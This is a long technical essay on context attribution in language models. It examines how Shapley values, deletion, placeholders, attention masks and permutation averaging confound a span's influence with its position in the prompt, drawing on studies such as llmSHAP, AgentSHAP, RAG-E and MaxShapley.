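Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of symptoms, asked which disease the patient most likely had, and scored each symptom. The model wrote a new answer for each subset of symptoms, and the subset's value was the similarity in meaning between that answer and the original one. To reduce the number of model calls, the program can store each subset's result under a key that ignores order. The subset containing fever and cough then has one stored value regardless of which symptom is added first, as the Shapley formula requires.

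Naudot and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant that removes spans only within a small sliding window and keeps everything outside it. With a window of three, no prompt lacks more than three symptoms, so the remaining text stays much closer to its original place than in the full calculation. However, this variant can introduce a positional bias of its own. In the paper's four-feature example, two features are interchangeable, but one stands at the edge of the list and falls into fewer windows. The algorithm as written gives them 1 and 0.75. (The paper prints ½ and ¼, but reaches the same conclusion, that the variant breaks symmetry.)

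*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores an agent's tools by removing tools from its list, rerunning the agent on the same request and comparing the new response with the original by similarity in meaning. Removing a tool also removes anything it would have returned, so the score covers the tool's output as well as its description. If the list is part of the prompt, the descriptions after the removed one also move to earlier positions.

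Horovicz tested this with GPT-4o-mini on requests for calculations, share prices and encyclopedia facts. In one experiment, the agent had three useful tools and four unrelated ones, such as an alarm and a hotel-booking tool. The expected tool averaged 0.53 and ranked first for six of seven requests, while the unrelated tools averaged 0.07. This gap is large enough to identify the main tool, but the four unrelated tools' scores add up to 0.28, more than half of the expected tool's score. A shift in the list or several kinds of random variation could have caused part of this, and the experiment had no control to separate them.

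Ye and Yoganarasimhan value reviews in two steps, each of which can be replaced with another method. One prompt has GPT-4o summarise a subset of reviews, and another has it rate how much relevant information the summary covers. To reduce the number of subsets, they join reviews with similar content into blocks and calculate Shapley values for the blocks. They then divide each block's value equally among its reviews, reasoning that similar documents should receive similar values.

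This equal split also removes differences due to position. In the example with two copies of the refund rule, each copy would get 0.5 if the block came first. The operator of a payment scheme probably wants this, but an auditor who needs to know which copy the agent used would lose that information. Joining similar documents into a block can also change the order of the text.

Shapley values are also used to audit a model's sensitivity to irrelevant wording, sometimes called token noise. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2024 marketing study in which Mohammadi scored separate parts of a prompt to measure how strongly the output depended on tokens with no relevant meaning. A positional effect could be mistaken for sensitivity to the wording, because an irrelevant phrase may score above zero either when the model reacts to the phrase or when adding it moves other text. Both effects matter when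 testing whether the prompt is fragile, but only the first matters when testing whether the model uses the phrase as evidence.

Patel and colleagues avoid rerunning the model on subsets altogether. Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model split the answer into key points and rate from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. For a question about the government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer, one key point is that Shirley Temple played the part and another is that she served as Chief of Protocol. The value of a set of sources is

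v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is source i's support for point j, the maximum is over the sources in S, and wⱼ is the point's weight. Only the best supporting source counts for each point. If one source supports a point with 1 and another with 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger source keeps the remaining 0.4, so their Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3. Sorting the ratings gives the exact values without any further model calls.

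In the toy game, an accurate rating would give the rule full support and the empty line none, so MaxShapley would correctly score the line at zero. But MaxShapley's attribution is corroborative, so it would credit the ten-day rule even if the five-star note had caused the refund.

Position can also affect the ratings. On 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources each, MaxShapley's top two sources matched the relevant ones better when the relevant sources came first in the list than when the order was random. The difference was 0.12 on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, equivalent to finding both sources instead of one in about five more questions. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before every model call. This keeps any source from always benefiting from a favorable position, though each call still uses one particular order.

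### Cost and random variation

The exact calculation requires a value for every subset. For Ye and Yoganarasimhan's eight reviews, this takes 255 summaries, each with four ratings, and costs about $1.30 per query. They estimate that the cost would exceed $520 million a month for a search engine with 400 million monthly queries. AgentSHAP tests each tool's removal separately and then samples other subsets, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools. Controlling for position by running every subset in a second prompt order would double these figures.

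Random variation between runs makes small effects harder to interpret. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's system, writing the summary accounts for about 53% of this variation and rating it for about 47%. Suppose the average of four ratings still varies from one summary to the next with a standard deviation of half a point. If these errors are independent, the Shapley value of each of the eight reviews has a standard deviation of about 0.12. A score of 1.83 would be far larger than that, but 0.17 would be hard to distinguish from zero, and a positional effect of 0.1 would be undetectable.

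Variation can also look like a positional effect. Patel and colleagues had a model rate two answers that both correctly called Connie May Fowler a memoirist. One came from four relevant sources and got 0.3. The other came from those sources plus an irrelevant one and got 1.0, although the only real difference between the answers was their wording. By this measure, the irrelevant source added 0.7. Each answer got the same rating in all ten repetitions, so repeating the ratings would not have exposed the problem. An investigator could easily conclude that the extra source had raised the score by moving the others to better positions.

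Comparing new answers with the original can raise the scores of unrelated tools in a similar way. If AgentSHAP's original response serves as its own reference, the full list has a similarity of 1. A new run will usually differ a little in wording, even if the missing tool was irrelevant. If such runs have a similarity of 0.9, the formula gives each of seven tools an extra (1 − 0.9)/7, or about 0.014, which would explain only a small part of the average of 0.07.

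Horovicz reports that scores from repeated runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means proportional scores. But one large score can dominate this measure. The scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.97, although the second tool has changed from helpful to harmful. High similarity therefore supports the choice of the most important tool but is weak evidence that the small scores are stable, and a positional effect would matter most for those small scores.

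Random generation can also break the Shapley axioms. Naudot and colleagues show that if the program samples a new answer each time a subset appears in the formula, the terms no longer cancel and the scores may not add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset restores this property, called efficiency, but the scores still depend on which answers were sampled and could change if the whole calculation ran again. RAG-E avoids the problem by keeping the answer fixed.

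### RAG-E's test for primacy bias

Randl and colleagues tested whether their attribution scores showed primacy bias, a tendency to favour text near the start. They compared prompts that listed documents in the search system's ranked order with prompts that listed them in random order, and plotted the average score at each position for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The first documents scored higher in the ranked prompts, but scores were spread evenly across positions when the documents were shuffled. They concluded that these models can find important information wherever it appears in the prompt, perhaps because the prompts were fairly short.

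In ranked prompts, the first document has three advantages: it is usually the most relevant, it comes first, and the prompt includes a statement that the documents are ordered from most to least relevant. Shuffling separates relevance from the other two advantages, but the first document still benefits from both, even though the statement is now false. A sloping curve in the shuffled prompts could therefore have come from either the document's position or the statement.

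The flat curve might seem to rule out both, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The toy game has a strong positional effect, and its average scores by place are flat too:

| Prompt order | Score in first place | Score in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Empty line, rule | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rule, empty line | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rule scores 0.2 more in first place than in second, and the empty line scores 0.2 less, so the two differences cancel. The same happens with any number of documents and any form of position bias, provided the output stays the same and the software closes the gaps and renumbers the documents. Each score compares shortened prompts that differ by one document. When the full prompt is in random order, the documents at any chosen places also form a random sequence, and once the gaps close, nothing in the prompt shows which places they came from. The average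 value of a prompt with s documents, Mₛ, therefore depends only on s. The average score at every place is

(Mₙ − M₀) / n

In RAG-E, the model wrote a new answer for each full prompt, so the outputs varied. If the model tended to base its answer on the first document, that document could still have scored higher on average. The flat curve is therefore some evidence against such a preference, but it doesn't show that the scores for a given answer are free of positional effects. Detecting those would require comparing the same documents' scores in different positions, instead of averaging over all the documents in each position.

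Another of their comparisons is more informative about relevance. They mixed retrieved documents with random ones from the collection and put either the retrieved or the random ones first. By their measure, high scores coincided with early positions most when the retrieved documents came first and least when the random ones did. So high scores tended to follow the retrieved documents towards the back. Relevance evidently outweighed position in these prompts, but the comparison doesn't show how much position contributed to the scores.

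An earlier version of the paper, which tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with ten documents per query, reached the opposite conclusion and reported an inherent primacy bias. Its figures include how often the search system's top document failed to make the model's three highest-scoring documents. With random scores, this would happen 70% of the time. On a collection of conversational questions, the results were:

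| Model | Ranked prompts | Shuffled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47.4% | 55.5% |
| Gemma | 51.4% | 61.8% |

These figures compare the same top-ranked document in different positions, so the cancellation in the toy game doesn't apply. After shuffling, its position is random, so the remaining gap below 70% (14.5 points for Llama and 8.2 for Gemma) must come mainly from its content. Putting it first widened the gap by another 8.1 points for Llama and 10.4 for Gemma, which could come from its position or from the instruction. The effect did not hold for every collection. On food-safety documents, Gemma's rate was 66.7% with ranked prompts and 63.9% with shuffled ones, both close to chance.

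The researchers also repeated the test on about 40% of the queries with a prompt that didn't mention ranking. On the conversational questions, Gemma still gave later documents lower scores when the documents were ranked, but its scores were flatter when they were shuffled. Llama's curves hardly differed between ranked and shuffled prompts, which the researchers took as a sign of stronger primacy bias. Because the prompt no longer mentioned ranking, Llama's remaining preference for earlier documents would have to come from their order or numbering, though the curves were less stable in this smaller test.

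## Keeping positions fixed with replacement text or attention masks

Most of the methods described so far delete spans and close the gaps, but their formulas don't require it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how the method removes part of the input, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each part's influence. ContextCite, for example, deletes sentences, explains the probability of a recorded response, and summarises the results with a linear fit. To avoid shifting the remaining text, an investigator can change the removal method and keep the other two choices.

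A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), points out that every such method rests on a set function, which assigns a value to each set of parts that remain. In the toy game, where an empty line (output 1) comes before the refund rule (output 2), a perfect placeholder changes just one of the four values:

| Tool outputs kept | Value with deletion | Value with a perfect placeholder |
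|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out, the linear fit and the Shapley value now all give the empty line 0 and the rule 0.6, because the rule adds 0.6 whether or not the line is present. Under deletion, the line scored −0.4 or −0.2, depending on the method. This example assumes a perfect placeholder, which keeps the rule in second place and has no effect of its own. Real placeholders always put something in the span's place, which may itself affect the model's output.

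### What can stand in for a span

The options differ in what they hold fixed, what they add and how much access to the model they need. The table includes attention masks for comparison.

| Ablation | What stays fixed | What it adds | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | Positions, order and total length | A topic of its own | The prompt and the model's tokenizer |
| Padding tokens | Positions, order and total length | A symbol that rarely occurs in the middle of a text | Raw token input |
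| Zeroed embeddings | Positions, order and total length | A vector that matches no word | The model's internals |
| Retrieved or generated infill of equal length | Positions, order and total length | New information | The prompt, plus a document collection or a second model |
| A short note that something was removed | Order and labels, but not length | An open sign of a gap | The prompt |
| Attention mask | Position numbers | A gap without text | The model's internals |

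"Equal length" means an equal number of tokens. Two sentences with the same number of words can differ by several tokens, so the investigator has to count with the model's own tokenizer. If a closed model's tokenizer isn't public, she can match lengths only roughly. Most of these options also require token probabilities to score a recorded action, but she can use the text-based options to rerun the agent without those probabilities.

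The choice of infill text can affect the attribution score. If the investigator replaces the tracking record in the refund example with another customer's record showing an on-time delivery, the agent has a reason to refuse the refund. The probability of the refund might then fall to 0.02, compared with 0.114 when the record was missing. The score would rise from 1.79 to 3.53, but part of it would measure the effect of the replacement's content.

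Averaging over many replacements makes the question more precise. If x stands for a text that could have filled the span's place, then

p(action | rest) = Σₓ p(x | rest) × p(action | rest, x)

is the probability of the action for someone who knows the rest of the context but not what the span said. Suppose the refund has a probability of 0.7 with a record of a late parcel and 0.02 with any other record. If one record in ten shows a late parcel, the average is 0.088 and the true record scores 2.05. If half of them do, the average is 0.36 and the score is only 0.64. A language model that reads the customer's complaint before writing the infill will produce late parcels more often than a random draw from the shop's files, so it will give the record a lower score. Neither answer is wrong, but an auditor needs to know which one she has.

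### Neutral text that isn't neutral

Neutral filler barely affected retrieval in Liu's tests, but there the answer stood in the prompt. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied questions that models answer from memory, such as completing "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. (A logit here is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.)

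On average, irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens lowered the right answer's logit by 0.38 to 1.45 in four models but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. The right answer's lead over the strongest competing answer often changed less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit fell by 1.45 but the lead fell by only 0.28. The prompts were only one line long, so an irrelevant sentence would probably matter less in an agent's long context. Still, an investigator can't assume that harmless-looking filler has no effect, or that its effect has the same sign in different models.

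Fillers that contain no words don't solve the problem. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of ranking tokens by their influence on the next word. They ablated the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the changes in the correct word's log-probability into one number, which is more negative when the ablation does more damage. They ran the test twice, once replacing the chosen tokens with zero vectors and once with padding tokens. Both versions keep every other token in place, so shifts in position can't explain any difference between their results.

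The table shows results for stories whose last word depends on the whole passage. Fisher Scope, one of the paper's own methods, looks for the tokens that most change the full set of predicted probabilities.

| Model | Random tokens, zeros | Random tokens, padding | Fisher Scope, zeros | Fisher Scope, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.34 | −1.17 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −0.54 | −1.41 | −1.86 |
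| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.63 | −1.67 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −0.25 | −1.81 | −0.52 |

Padding did more damage than zeros in the LLaMA and Qwen models, but in Gemma-3 4B it cut the measured effect of the important tokens by more than two thirds. In Gemma-3 1B on a translation task, switching from zeros to padding moved the result for random tokens from −0.41 to −0.85 and the result for the important tokens picked by Fisher Scope from −1.39 to −1.03, which shrank the gap between them from 0.98 to 0.18.

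The paper's main conclusion held when the filler changed, since one of its three methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and task under padding. With zeros, an older method, integrated gradients, had won on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Comparisons between methods may therefore be fairly robust to the choice of filler, but the size of an individual score depends on it, so a score of 0.5 means little unless we know what replaced the span.

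Some fillers can act as attention sinks, drawing a large share of attention regardless of the surrounding text. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues avoided markers for the beginning or end of a text for this reason, but Qwen's padding token doubles as its end-of-text marker, so the Qwen results may include this effect. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for reasoning models, uses end-of-sequence tokens as its standard replacement. It keeps the response fixed, replaces the source tokens at the same positions, and divides the change in the response's log-probability among the source tokens. If the replacements act as sinks, that change includes the damage they cause.

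A short note such as "tool output removed" is easy to write and tells the model openly that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* shows how much such signs can matter. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document together with a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which rewards finding the missing lines and penalises naming others:

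| Model | Gap closed | "Missing line" marker | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The researchers suggest that a marker helps because it gives attention something to attend to, which a closed gap doesn't. Even a row of underscores helped, so a placeholder needn't contain words to signal an omission. The models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may well notice closed gaps more often. The task also differs from ablation because the models had the original for comparison and were looking for omissions.

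Noticing a gap can change what an agent does next. If a note says that the tracking record is missing, the agent may be more likely to fetch the record again, which lowers the probability of the refund. A leave-one-out score would count the whole drop as the record's influence, even though part of it comes from the note rather than the lost information.

### How closely deletion and replacement agree

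The most direct comparison is in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, which found similar averages when documents were deleted and when they were replaced with neutral text of matching length. Liu, Wang and colleagues built pools of documents in which exactly two necessary documents gave different correct answers. They added other documents to reach totals of up to 24 and shuffled the order. They then held the response fixed and measured how far its log-probability per token fell when they ablated each document.

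The ranking test measured what fraction of the answers the highest-scoring documents covered. With deletion, these documents covered 79.2%, about one percentage point more than with replacement.

The conclusion that displacement of the remaining text doesn't drive the scores is based on averages, so deletion and replacement could still disagree about many individual documents. Deletion missed 20.8% of the answers and replacement missed about 21.8%. These averages are consistent with the two methods disagreeing on anywhere from about 1% of the answers, if their misses overlapped as much as possible, to about 43%, if their misses didn't overlap at all.

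Shuffling the order can also make errors cancel in the average. Suppose two documents each score 0.3 under replacement, but deletion gives 0.5 to the one before the key passage and 0.1 to the one after it. The average is 0.3 under both methods, although deletion makes the first document look five times as important as the second. The probe by Liu, Wang and colleagues also sets negative scores to zero before converting them to shares, which would hide an error like the empty line's −0.4.

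The comparison between deletion and replacement is also limited because it concerns a much flatter decline in document use than the one on which the paper bases its argument. The elasticity, which measures how fast the use of each document fell as documents were added, was −0.104 for deletion and −0.112 for replacement. The paper's main estimate, which uses a calibrated threshold for whether the model used a document, is −0.68.

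The result is still useful for anyone scoring short documents in search results. In the paper's main experiments, prompts with up to 24 documents had at most 5,485 tokens. Deleting one document from such a prompt moves the others by a couple of hundred tokens, which evidently has little effect on average. To check whether individual scores agree, researchers could correlate each document's two scores and report the largest differences within each prompt. The experiment already produces both scores, so this would need no further model runs.

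In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found larger differences with a much harsher ablation. They kept only the 20% of a text's tokens that an explanation ranked as most important, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that would give away the label. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words preserve 79% of the model's support for "positive", measured above its level for an empty text, when the other words are deleted, but only 39% when they are replaced.

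To judge an explanation, Basu and Chakraborty compared it with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size under the same ablation. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats, so 50% is chance. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. Three results for explanations based on attention show how the two ablations can differ:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
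|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, logical relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, logical relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in about two thirds of cases, usually by a small margin (median 1.7 points). On long reviews, infill gave the higher rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while infill at least preserves its length. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the ablation moved the result across their 55% threshold for positive evidence.

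The experiment doesn't isolate position. Infill keeps "seductive" in its place but also surrounds it with words that aren't from the original text, and either the position or the new words could change the result. Ablating 80% of a text is also very different from removing one tool output out of four. The gap between deletion and infill also depends on the type of explanation. For Llama-3.2 on pairs of sentences, explanations based on gradients scored about 83% under both ablations, while those based on attention fell by 44 points. An investigator therefore can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every score.

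### Hiding a span with an attention mask

An attention mask hides the span without replacement text. The program sets the match score between a later token and each token of the span to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, before the softmax (the step that turns match scores into weights). The span's tokens then get a weight of zero, and all other tokens keep their position numbers.

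*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* removes tokens in this way in every layer and attention head. It also allows partial removal, with a setting between 0 and 1 for each token, because its method for approximating all leave-one-out scores needs a smooth function. According to the paper, researchers haven't agreed on how to implement partial removal for context attribution.

The mask has to apply to every later token, not only to the tokens of the action. If it hides tool output B only from the final command, the word "cents" can still affect the command through record C, as in the earlier example. An early layer carries information from "cents" into the representation of "5,000", and the command's tokens attend to that representation in a later layer.

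Hiding B from all later tokens in every layer blocks this route completely. Before the first layer, each token's representation depends only on the token itself. In each layer, a token after B combines its representation only with those of other tokens outside B, which contain nothing from B. B's content therefore can't reach the command, however many layers the model has. The command can still include information that the agent wrote down after reading B, because that text remains in the context.

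Masking only some layers leaves a similar leak. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, blocks attention in windows of neighbouring layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer. It also distinguishes between blocking attention while the model processes its input and while it generates an action. Processing the full prompt once and then hiding B's stored keys and values from the command would save time but leak, because C's stored values would already contain information from B.

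Intermediate tokens can carry a lot of information. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions with the passage first, then the question, then the answer options. It blocked the options from attending to the passage and left all other attention unchanged. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.5%, even though the position that produces the answer could still read the passage directly. Without the mask, the models had evidently relied on information from the passage that the options had taken in.

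Kukreja and colleagues blocked only the last position from attending to an irrelevant prefix, in the middle third of each model's layers, and the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. In a separate test, they left attention unchanged but replaced the same heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs from a run without the prefix. This recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where short prefixes had raised the logit and the replacement recovered nothing reliable with long ones. The difference between the two tests is not all leakage through other tokens, since the last position could also have read the prefix in earlier layers. Still, an auditor who used only the first test would have concluded that the prefix hardly mattered.

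### Attention that moves elsewhere

Hiding a span increases the attention weight on everything else, just as deleting it does. Kukreja and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a single attention head. Let a be the share of attention that the hidden text received, P its contribution to the head's output, and U the contribution of all other tokens. The original output is P + U. After masking, every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so the output changes by

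−P + (a / (1 − a)) U

If the hidden span had 90% of a head's attention, masking it removes its contribution and also multiplies the remaining attention weights by ten. This scaling holds when the inputs to the head are fixed, but in a full run the mask also changes the inputs to later layers.

Both terms can matter. Kukreja and colleagues applied them separately in a group of heads selected because irrelevant text weakened their support for the right answer. Removing P accounted for most of the drop in support for distracting words, while strengthening U increased the direct support for the right answer. The irrelevant text had weakened that support mainly by competing for attention and changing what the other tokens contributed. In GPT-2 XL, a short prefix lowered these heads' direct support for the right answer by 2.95 units, and the prefix's own tokens accounted for only 0.04 of that.

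A placeholder limits the redistribution of attention because its tokens take up attention in the span's place, though not necessarily the same amount. A mask puts nothing in the span's place, so a score from a masked run can include the effect of other documents receiving more attention. That effect counts as the span's influence if an engineer wants to know what would happen without the span, but not if an auditor wants to know whether the agent used the span as evidence.

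### A mask is a deletion with a gap

For his exam questions, Liu implemented the mask by deleting the filler and raising all later position numbers by the length of the deleted text. He checked on a Llama model that this gave the same results as an explicit mask. The results match because once no later token can attend to a span, nothing the model computes for that span can affect the answer. Masking therefore differs from ordinary deletion only in the position numbers.

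So a mask holds fixed only one of a transformer's two sources of order. It preserves position encoding, but causal attention works as if the span had been deleted. If the refund rule in the toy game has less effect in second place because of its position number, masking the empty line leaves the value at 0.6 and the line scores 0. If the rule has less effect because an earlier span competes with it in causal attention, masking the line raises the value to 1 and the line scores −0.4, as it does under deletion. In a model with no position encoding, masking and deletion would always give the same score. Masking therefore controls for less of the effect of order in recent models that leave position encoding out of the layers that read the whole context.

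This makes it useful to compare all three ablations. The difference between a masked run and a deleted one is the effect of the position numbers alone. The difference between a placeholder run and a masked one is the effect of having text in the gap, including the text's content and the attention it takes up.

The gap left by masking can itself lower accuracy. After a mask hides the 400 tokens of B, the nearest earlier token that the first token of C can attend to is 401 positions back. Gaps like this do not occur in ordinary training text. In Liu's retrieval test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly accurate with the filler visible. With the filler masked, its accuracy was 93% at 8,000 tokens, 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000. On exam questions with 4,096 tokens of filler, masking the filler lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 53.9%.

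These results suggest that masking one short tool output does little damage, though Liu didn't test gaps that short. Masking a long log file or web page could do much more damage. The risk may also be higher in models with sliding-window layers. In a layer where each token can attend only to the 512 most recent tokens, including itself, the first token after a masked span of 600 tokens can attend only to itself.

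Many models attend heavily to a marker at the very start of the prompt. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, found that blocking attention to this marker severely damaged performance. Liu kept the first tokens visible for this reason. To score the system prompt in the refund example, an investigator should mask the operator's rules but not the start marker. Masking both may make the rules seem far more important than they are.

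Because a mask changes the model's computation, researchers need a comparison to show how much of the effect is specific to the hidden text. As a control, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between named options, blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers. A context-attribution study could similarly mask an irrelevant span of the same length at about the same distance from the action. In Liu's test, masking random numbers caused a drop of 1.20 nats, so a score of 1.2 for a real document of that length would be no evidence that the model had used it.

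*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head. It then scores spans in a new prompt from the attention weights in a single unaltered run, so scoring doesn't move text or leave a gap. But if the training ablations contain positional errors that vary with attention, the learned head weights can reproduce them.

### When the ablated input is unfamiliar

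A general objection to explanation by removal is that it tests the model on inputs unlike its training data. If replacing a sentence with padding tokens disrupts the model, a drop in the action's probability may be due more to the disruption than to the loss of the sentence. The objection also applies to masks, even though they leave the words unchanged, because gaps in the position numbers are unlike the training data too.

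Deleting a whole document may give the model a more familiar input than filling its place with question marks, because a prompt with three tool outputs is no stranger than one with four if the remaining text still makes sense. The control that best preserves positions can therefore disrupt the model most. This is a good reason to keep deletion as one of several ablations, even when position is the main concern.

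One way to answer the objection is to use realistic replacement text, as infill does. Basu and Chakraborty draw replacement tokens from the same collection of texts, but acknowledge that these may still carry hints about the label. Single tokens from other reviews also don't form natural sentences, as their example "gorgeous a seductive an" shows. Whole documents from other prompts would look more natural to an agent, but they would add new information, which is what made the on-time parcel a poor replacement for the tracking record.

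Another approach is to fine-tune the model on altered inputs until they no longer disrupt it, as the earlier evaluation method F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor wants to explain the model the company deployed, and fine-tuning produces a different one. This objection seems decisive for an audit of a refund that has already happened, but it may matter less to a researcher comparing attribution methods in general.

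Random controls address the problem without changing the model. An explanation gets no credit for damage that ablating any set of tokens would cause. In 120 tests of step-by-step reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their approach with ERASER, an older benchmark that uses raw scores without random controls. On one measure, the two disagreed in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of these the result was positive under ERASER but not under the comparison with random tokens. One explanation had a raw score of 0.95 but scored higher than only 19% of the random sets.

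A random control corrects for the average damage from altering text, but if the random sets are drawn from the whole prompt, it doesn't correct for any difference between altering text near the question and altering text further away. For a single document in an agent's context, the control span should therefore be the same length as the document and as close to it as possible.

Basu and Chakraborty also recommend using several ablations and trusting results on which the ablations agree. They support this with four cases in which an explanation picked out words like "a" instead of opinion words, and both ablations correctly gave it a win rate of zero. Their examples of good explanations are weaker support, since the main evidence that they were good is their high win rates. Two ablations can also agree because they share an error. Deletion and a full mask, for instance, both free up the attention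 that the span received, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of reduced competition for attention. Agreement between deletion and neutral text is more informative, because deletion moves the remaining spans, while neutral text keeps them in place but adds new words.

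## Averaging over arrangements of the context

Placeholders and masks keep the remaining text in the positions where the agent read it. In permutation averaging, the investigator instead scores the spans in many different orders and averages the results. Over all possible orders, every span occupies every position equally often, so no span gains an advantage from its position.

However, averaging doesn't fully remove the positional confound, because ablating a span from a shuffled prompt still leaves a gap, and the investigator has to decide what to do with it.

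### Values for sequences instead of sets

The ordinary Shapley formula needs one value for each set of spans, whereas permutation averaging needs one for each sequence. Game theorists had already studied such games, because what a group earns can depend on the order in which its members join. Sanchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, proposed a version of the Shapley value for them. If ω(σ) is the value of the sequence σ, the score of span i is

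φᵢ = Σ_S [(n − |S| − 1)! / (n! (|S| + 1))] Σ_σ Σ_ℓ [ω(σ with i at place ℓ) − ω(σ)]

The sums run over every set S without i, every order σ of that set, and every place ℓ where i could go. This is equivalent to adding the spans one at a time in random order. When i is added, the spans already present are in a random order, and i goes into a random place among them. The score of i is the average change in value from inserting it.

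This is the only score that satisfies the four Shapley axioms in a form adapted to sequences. Efficiency now means that the scores add up to the average value of the full prompt over all n! orders. A span is a null player, with a guaranteed score of zero, only if inserting it never changes the value, whatever the sequence or position.

Nowak and Radzik's earlier proposal (1994) always puts the newcomer last. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) compares the two values in a game where one order of all the players is worth 1 and every other sequence is worth 0. With three players, the 1994 value gives 1/6 to the last player in that order and nothing to the others, while the Sanchez-Bergantiños value gives each player 1/18. In *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, Feng, Driessen and Still consider the Sanchez-Bergantiños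 value fairer because it covers every position in which a player could join.

In the toy game, a prompt is worth 1 when the refund rule stands first, 0.6 when it stands second and 0 without it. The empty line changes the value only if it joins after the rule, which happens in half of the joining orders. It then goes in front of the rule half the time, lowering the value by 0.4, and behind it half the time, changing nothing. Its score is therefore

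½ × (½ × (−0.4) + ½ × 0) = −0.1

The rule gets 0.9 and the line gets −0.1. These scores add up to 0.8, the average of 0.6 and 1, as efficiency requires. Averaging has halved the line's Shapley score of −0.2, but the line still counts against a refund even though it doesn't mention refunds.

The error remains because closing the gap makes the prompt shorter. The rule is always first and worth 1 when it is alone, but when the line is present, the rule is first only half the time and worth 0.8 on average. Shuffling removes any positional advantage one span has over another, but each added span still pushes each of the others back half a place on average.

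Adding documents shrinks the error per document but may not shrink the total error. Suppose one rule stands among 19 empty documents. Its value is 1 in first place, drops by 0.05 with each later place through the tenth, and then stays constant. The empty documents score about −0.007 each, or −0.13 in total. The rule scores 0.79, although its average value over the 20 places is 0.66.

The 1994 value gives the empty line 0 and the rule 0.8, because adding a line at the end never moves the rule to a later position. This works for only one direction of bias. If the rule had its full effect directly before the question and a weaker one further away, adding the line after it would lower the value from 1 to 0.6, and the line would score −0.2.

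### Presence and place as separate players

*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) treats each item of a text as two players, one for the item's presence and one for its place, so a text of n items becomes a game with 2n players. Removing the presence player puts something else in the item's slot, and removing the place player lets the item move. The ordinary Shapley formula then divides the credit among all the players.

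Items can move in two ways. Suppose a text consists of a, b, c and d, and the game currently includes the place players of a and b. In the absolute-position version, a and b keep their places and only c and d can swap. In the relative-order version, a and b must stay together in that order but can move along the text, as in "c a b d". Deletion keeps the remaining spans in the same relative order but changes their places, so the absolute-position version is closer to the positional confound.

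In the toy game with a perfect placeholder, the absolute version gives 0.67 to the rule's presence, 0 to the empty line's presence and −0.03 to each place. Both places get the same score because neither item in a list of two can move without the other. The scores add up to 0.6, the value of the actual prompt, so they account for this prompt's value rather than an average prompt's.

Lu and Datta first tested the method on small networks that classified sequences of eight symbols. One network detected a repeated symbol at the start, another a repeat in any two adjacent positions, and a third a repeat anywhere. For a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, all three correctly output yes. Ordinary Shapley values gave identical explanations for all three, crediting the first two symbols. The order-sensitive values also credited the positions of these symbols in the first two networks but not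 in the third, where order makes no difference.

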